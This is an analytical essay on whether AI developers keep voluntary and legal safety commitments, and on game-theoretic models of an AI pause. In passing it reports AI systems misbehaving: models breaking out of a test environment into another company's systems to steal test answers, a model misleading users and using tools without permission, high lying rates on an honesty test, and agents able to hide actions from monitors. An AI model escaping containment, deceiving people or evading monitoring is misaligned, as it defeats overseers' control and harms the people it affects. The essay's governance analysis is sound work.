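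Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess whether companies had kept their commitments, using what each had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

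The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, though it may have good reason to keep quiet, since details of its defenses could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Other scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they had no models that produced either.

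The differences between indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that parties comply most readily with promises that require little change.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged less than 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, a high score doesn't show that signing changed anything, which is the selection problem von Stein raised about treaties. Some of the later signers also had fewer ways to score because they mostly didn't develop their own models.

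### Anthropic's promise to pause

Unlike the White House commitments, safety frameworks often require a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

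Anthropic's policy used if-then rules. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. If the protections weren't ready in time, it would pause development and release.

The promise had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether that condition was met.

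Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It activated these filters for some models in May 2025, as part of its third level of safeguards. The company might have built something similar without the policy, but the filters took real work and the policy had called for them in advance.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It argued mainly that the risk from AI depends on what all frontier developers do. If it stopped while the others continued, it said, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that it couldn't meet some of the higher standards alone. A report by the research organization RAND had found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require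 help from national security agencies.

The first argument resembles that of a fleet that expects the other fleet to fish the closed ground anyway, and so would only lose by staying out. Anthropic adds that outsiders would be worse off too if it stayed out. This may be true, but a company that cared only about profit could make the same argument, so we can infer little from it about Anthropic's motives. The second argument is closer to the management school's view that parties often break promises because they can't keep them. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, so in 2023 nobody could have known what keeping the promise would require.

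### A rule that discourages bad news

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, on another reason for the change. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

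Suppose a company's tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that would trigger safeguards costing $10 million. The company saves $10 million by deciding that it hasn't. If the threshold instead triggers a pause costing $2 billion, the same decision saves 200 times as much. A stricter rule offers more protection if the company judges its models honestly, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to judge them dishonestly.

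Tests of a model's risks are often inconclusive. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says that in such cases it has assumed the risk is high and added the safeguards. That counts against the suspicion that it always gave in to the pressure. However, it also says that the third level of safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so this record can't show what it would have done if assuming a high risk had meant a long pause.

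### What critics said about the change

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first viewed the change rather negatively because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have damaged the company's reputation, they thought, and an actual pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead anyway, which would attract much less attention.

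Critics also responded to the collective-action argument. They said that if only rules that apply to everyone can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for such rules. They added that it could have made promises that didn't depend on its competitors and would have been only a small burden, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

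In the end, Williams and Freund took a more positive view. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that wasn't true. They also valued what Anthropic added, especially regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But the company still mostly reports on itself, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

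Gallagher is more critical. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and considers the change evidence that companies abandon promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors who pay for expensive training runs would not accept promises that reduce their returns.

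Anthropic removed the promise from its policy before its models had definitely reached the levels that would have required a pause, so the removal wasn't a breach, just as a country that leaves OPEC no longer has a quota to exceed. A record of breaches would therefore miss the most important change in any developer's promises so far. One weakness of the policy as a commitment device was that Anthropic could release itself from it. Doing so made some people trust Anthropic's other promises less.

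### Three disputed breaches

Gallagher also describes three cases in which the Midas Project said companies had released models without following their frameworks, and all three companies responded to the claims.

The first case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity, as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently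 over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

OpenAI published this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model, so it predates the complaint. But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied on substitutes. Its critics thought the original wording was clear, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Chayes and Chayes blame many treaty lapses on ambiguous wording. However, a state usually has to defend its reading to the other parties, while OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation.

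Google's case depends on which model its customers were using. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

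If the inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong. That still wouldn't prove that Google broke its framework, because the additional evaluations may have been enough. Outsiders can't tell unless Google publishes those evaluations.

xAI's rule was much clearer because it contained a number. In August 2025, the company said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as programming models often do. If the framework didn't exempt programming models, xAI broke the rule, and this is the strongest of the three accusations.

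A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49 percent, just below the limit. The rule may have led xAI to train a more honest model. Or the company may have trained the model to do well on this particular test, much as some American cities seem to have had cleaner air on days when monitors were running. One score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or to rule out chance.

These cases can't show how often developers comply, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has no reason to list releases that followed the rules, and outsiders can't see violations that companies hide. The cases do suggest that a precise rule is easier to enforce, since OpenAI could dispute the meaning of its vaguer rule, while xAI had to argue that its limit didn't apply.

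### When OpenAI stopped training

In its framework, OpenAI also promised to stop developing any model that reached the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, this level includes models that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it required flaws "of all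 severity levels", which left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't directly say whether the models had reached that level. It later called a different model, Astra, the first it had placed there, so it evidently decided that the July models fell short.

On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in its model Astra, and it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18.

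Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety. The company said the new security work had caused delays and great cost. Monitoring alone now adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what it described as much stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the company's most capable broadly released one. The promise to halt had delayed some work for weeks, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning.

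That isn't necessarily a breach, since the framework allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI decided what was suitable, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is also hard to tell how much the promise contributed to the pause. A company whose models have just broken into another's systems has other good reasons to stop and fix its security, including lawsuits, worried customers and the risk to its own networks.

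OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on October 1.

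One procedure that OpenAI introduced in August may be easier to follow than its promise to halt. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping one training run for an afternoon is far less disruptive than stopping a whole model for months, so staff have less reason to explain the alarm away. The rule also makes a pause the default when the evidence is unclear.

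### A model that stayed unreleased

In September, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due in October. People had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that it also sometimes carried on without asking and used outside tools when this could be risky. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the halt in training.

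The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a release it has already paid for. It is weaker evidence that a developer would protect outsiders at its own expense. Many of the people GPT-6.1 Astra would have misled were OpenAI's customers, who could have switched to a competitor. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies lose far more reputation when they deceive investors than when they pollute. A model that customers loved but that mainly endangered other people would be a harder test.

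The loss was also limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it hoped to build later models on the same base as the canceled one. By December, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Holding back a model for good while competitors sold similar ones would have meant a much larger loss.

### Fines for breaking one's own rules

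California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. A company still chooses most of what goes into its framework, but the state can now fine it for ignoring that framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027.

Gallagher puts the maximum fine in California at $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, a rate at which a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

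Whether a fine deters a company from breaking a promise depends on how the fine compares with the gain. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, or about $19 million a week, and the company could release it a week earlier by skipping a promised safeguard. Even if the state were certain to impose the maximum fine for one violation, the company would still gain about $18 million. The state would have to prove about 20 violations to cancel the gain.

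The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million. A fine of that size would deter the early release if the company thought it had more than about a 3 percent chance of paying it.

American fines are too small to explain much of what developers do. Experts told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is several times the maximum fine for one violation, so OpenAI must have had other reasons to spend the money.

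SB 53 still gives the state's attorney general a reason to investigate a disputed release, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have been the law's first test. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and the attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

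The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined only for breaking rules they have written down. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. If she is right, the promise to pause was never in the document that California could enforce, and Anthropic could drop it without breaking the law.

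Downs and colleagues described this pattern in treaties, where parties that expect enforcement may prefer a shallower agreement. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would limit the problem. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the lack of detailed standards in SB 53, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good ones. Both could be right, since Gallagher doesn't want legislators to write the technical rules either.

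### Evaluators inside the companies

A fine works only if someone notices the breach, and outsiders know little about models that a company uses only internally. Some developers now let independent evaluators review their internal systems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they reported in October.

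These arrangements are becoming more regular. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. All four can publish their own findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

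Embedded evaluators resemble the foreign observers on Soviet whaling ships, who helped reduce illegal catches even though they couldn't impose fines. But the whaling commission had clear quotas, so observers could check compliance by counting whales. It is harder for an evaluator to judge whether a company followed an ambiguous framework. Evaluators also depend on the company for access, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for work, and a company that dislikes their findings may not renew the arrangement.

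### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord asks companies to set up four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

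The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no such checks, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also concerns how companies supervise their models, and its four layers don't specify when a company must hold a model back.

The six companies' commitments originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted by The Standard.

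Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they may find it much harder to learn what the auditor concludes, because the accord sends the reports to the company's own board. The companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place, and they have set no date for the auditors to finish.

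## Models of an AI pause and proposals to enforce one

Under the White House accord, each company checks its own models, whatever its competitors do. In 2026, people at several frontier developers also discussed a promise under which a company slows down only if the others do too.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and in June it offered a conditional version. *When AI builds itself* said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional commitment protects a company from being the only one to hold back. But Anthropic stated only an expectation, which depends on systems for checking that everyone has stopped. Those systems don't exist yet, so the condition can't be met and Anthropic can't currently break the commitment.

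Scientific American reports that skeptics saw such announcements as business strategy, and that this one came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. A company that expects its competitors to refuse such an offer can improve its reputation by making it and give up nothing. Anthropic would have to give something up only if the others accepted, so the offer is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if they did.

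In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't say when anyone should use it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to pace development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

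In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to slow down, not stop. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

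In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A law would bind every American developer at once, so no company would have to trust its American competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the five principles behind the proposal but doubts that the tests and audits would have any force. He thinks a company could easily game a required risk report.

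### Why a pact between companies may be illegal

Without such a law, companies that agreed to slow down together might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

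He illustrates the problem with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each developer signs a contract with a shared auditor that triggers the pauses, and highest if the developers sign a pact with one another.

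Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Price cartels have used similar methods to stop their members from cheating. A court would have to distinguish a safety pact from a cartel by its purpose, and judges have been unwilling to accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders. Even so, a company that joined a pause would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

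Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. The Justice Department's antitrust chief also thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy that lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them, as a pause would require.

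Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. During a pause, the leading companies could keep selling their current models without paying to train new ones or worrying that a competitor would overtake them. They might profit from a pause even if it made nobody safer. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches certain thresholds, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. But such a law would apply only in the country that passed it, so a pause that included Chinese developers would also need an agreement between governments.

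### A pause between two states

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two states, one leading in AI and the other six months behind. They agree to stop improving their models' capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each can comply or secretly advance. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
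| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each of two states and that strategic control is worth another 4, which goes entirely to a state that advances AI alone and is otherwise split equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A state that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, as with the two fishing fleets.

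Suppose a state restarts its own program if it discovers a breach in time. Both states then get 1.0, as they would in a race. A state that secretly advances gains 0.7 if it succeeds, for a payoff of 3.2, but getting caught reduces that payoff by 2.2, to 1.0. It is therefore indifferent between breaching and complying when the chance of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

At that level of monitoring, a breach would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The risk of failure is enough to deter a government with these payoffs, but it would do little to deter one that misjudges the odds or values control more highly. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, and each state would then pay more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

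### Why the agreement runs out

The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so the leader has that long to respond. If monitoring uncovers a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32 percent, *m* must be 0.383/*w*, or about 0.032 for a 12-month window.

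Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 times *m*, or 0.86 at the start. Cooperation is then worth 1.64 to each, still better than the 1.0 from a race. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap between the two states' models hasn't changed. The leader has less time to notice, so the states need more monitoring to keep the chance of timely detection at 32 percent.

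| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.89 months and cooperation is worth exactly as much as a race. After that, the states could still deter a breach, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Slow detection also weakened agreements in the models of repeated dealings, but the time available to respond in those models didn't shrink while everyone complied.

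The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
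| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the pause. A secret program started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond. In the basic example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. It slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to learn, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower with as much computing power as the leader doesn't depend on the leader's discoveries and closes the same gap in 4.4 months. The states could never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

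If the states start with equally capable models, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead that state needs before the other can no longer respond. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can hold.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A breach is then less tempting, so a 27 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter one, and each state has more to gain from paying for monitoring. If the agreement ends, the follower has to return to its own, weaker safety program, or it would get the benefit of matched research without complying.

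### When the threat to restart fails

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, so the 18.9 months are an illustration, not a forecast. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both states have paid for monitoring, because each does better by advancing if it expects the other to advance.

Monitoring deters a breach only if the other state would restart its own program in response. With Gan's payoffs it would, because a race is worth 1.0 and staying paused is worth 0.6. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race is above about 53 percent and the other numbers stay the same, that state does better to stay paused and let its rival win. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Barrett found a similar weakness in environmental treaties.

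In Gan's own simulation of AI development, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race more survivable, which takes 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the states would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

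The model also assumes that the follower wins a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The model therefore fits situations where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it for an attack.

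### When fear makes a pause attractive

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question whether a state would benefit from breaking a pause. They model two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike losing to a rival, a catastrophe harms everyone, and the harm may far exceed the benefit of winning.

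In a simplified example, suppose two equal states are competing, and winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins. But each state that races has a separate 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case neither wins and both lose *C*. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better when *C* is above 2.3. If the rival races, pausing is better when *C* is above 2.8.

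Both states therefore race if *C* is below 2.3, and both pause if it is above 2.8. In between, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues find these three patterns in their own model, and a fourth in which the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it. Like Gan, they find that near-equal rivals are the most tempted to race. They also find that a pause is easier when the loser still benefits from the winner's technology. In the example, if losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, pausing would be the better response to a pause when *C* was above 1.3.

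Fear of catastrophe can therefore support a pause or undermine it, depending on what causes the catastrophe. In Gan's game, a secret program that advances alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent, the program wouldn't be worth running even if nobody could detect it, so the states wouldn't need monitoring. But if states fear catastrophe only when both race, they are more reluctant to restart after a breach, which weakens deterrence.

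In both models, the outcome depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited but improving, and cite open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls showing growing concern about AI. These are only indirect evidence of what governments believe. In September 2026, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Two of the paper's seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

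### What inspectors would check

Gan's main example of a verified pause is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

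Counting chips works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Sales records wouldn't show where smuggled chips had ended up. Chips that report their location could help, as could searches for undeclared data centers.

Inspectors can easily find a declared data center, but they also need to know what its chips are doing. A pause would still let developers serve customers and do safety research, and the same chips can also train a more capable model, so a busy data center would not be evidence of a breach. Inspectors would need training records that show what each job did, and some way to check that the records were complete. Anthropic considers this harder than verifying arms treaties, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It also notes that governments took decades to build the infrastructure and trust behind earlier arms inspections.

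Evaluators inside the companies could check some of this. Amodei argues that they can see whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Mowshowitz writes that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. States would also worry about exposing secrets, much as armies worry that inspectors will reveal their missiles' positions. Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that inspections use, not the secrets they might expose. If inspections revealed the leader's methods, the follower could catch up faster, which would shorten the response window.

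Inspectors also have to find a breach in time for the other side to respond. Detection within ten months would be fast enough at the start of Gan's pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months, so ten months would be too slow. A long agreement would therefore need to require faster detection over time.

### How a pause would end

According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The fishing moratorium in the Donut Hole has an unusually clear end condition: fishing can resume once the stock reaches a set size. AI safety has no comparable number. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" and strong public support. Scientists could disagree for years about whether that consensus existed, and a government eager to restart would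 have a reason to say that it did.

A fixed date avoids this dispute and can make cheating less attractive. If Gan's pause lasted 11 months, the leader would restart before even an undetected program could catch up. Renewing a short pause wouldn't preserve this advantage, because a state that had cheated during the first period would begin the second with a head start. The two sides would have to check each other thoroughly before every renewal. Another drawback of a fixed date is that safety research may not be finished by then.

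Progress would be much faster after a long pause because the states would have far more chips. In Gan's simulation, the leader normally takes 18 months to go from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, it takes 3.6 months. The simulated chance of catastrophe still falls from 80 to 2.3 percent because both states have done three more years of safety research. That drop also depends on the winner ending the danger from the other state's program. If the other program continues until it is finished, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent in a race.

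The states could also agree to limit their computing power. If it stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would no longer shrink, and progress after the restart would be less sudden. But the same chips also serve customers, so this agreement would be deeper and more expensive to keep.

### The case against pausing

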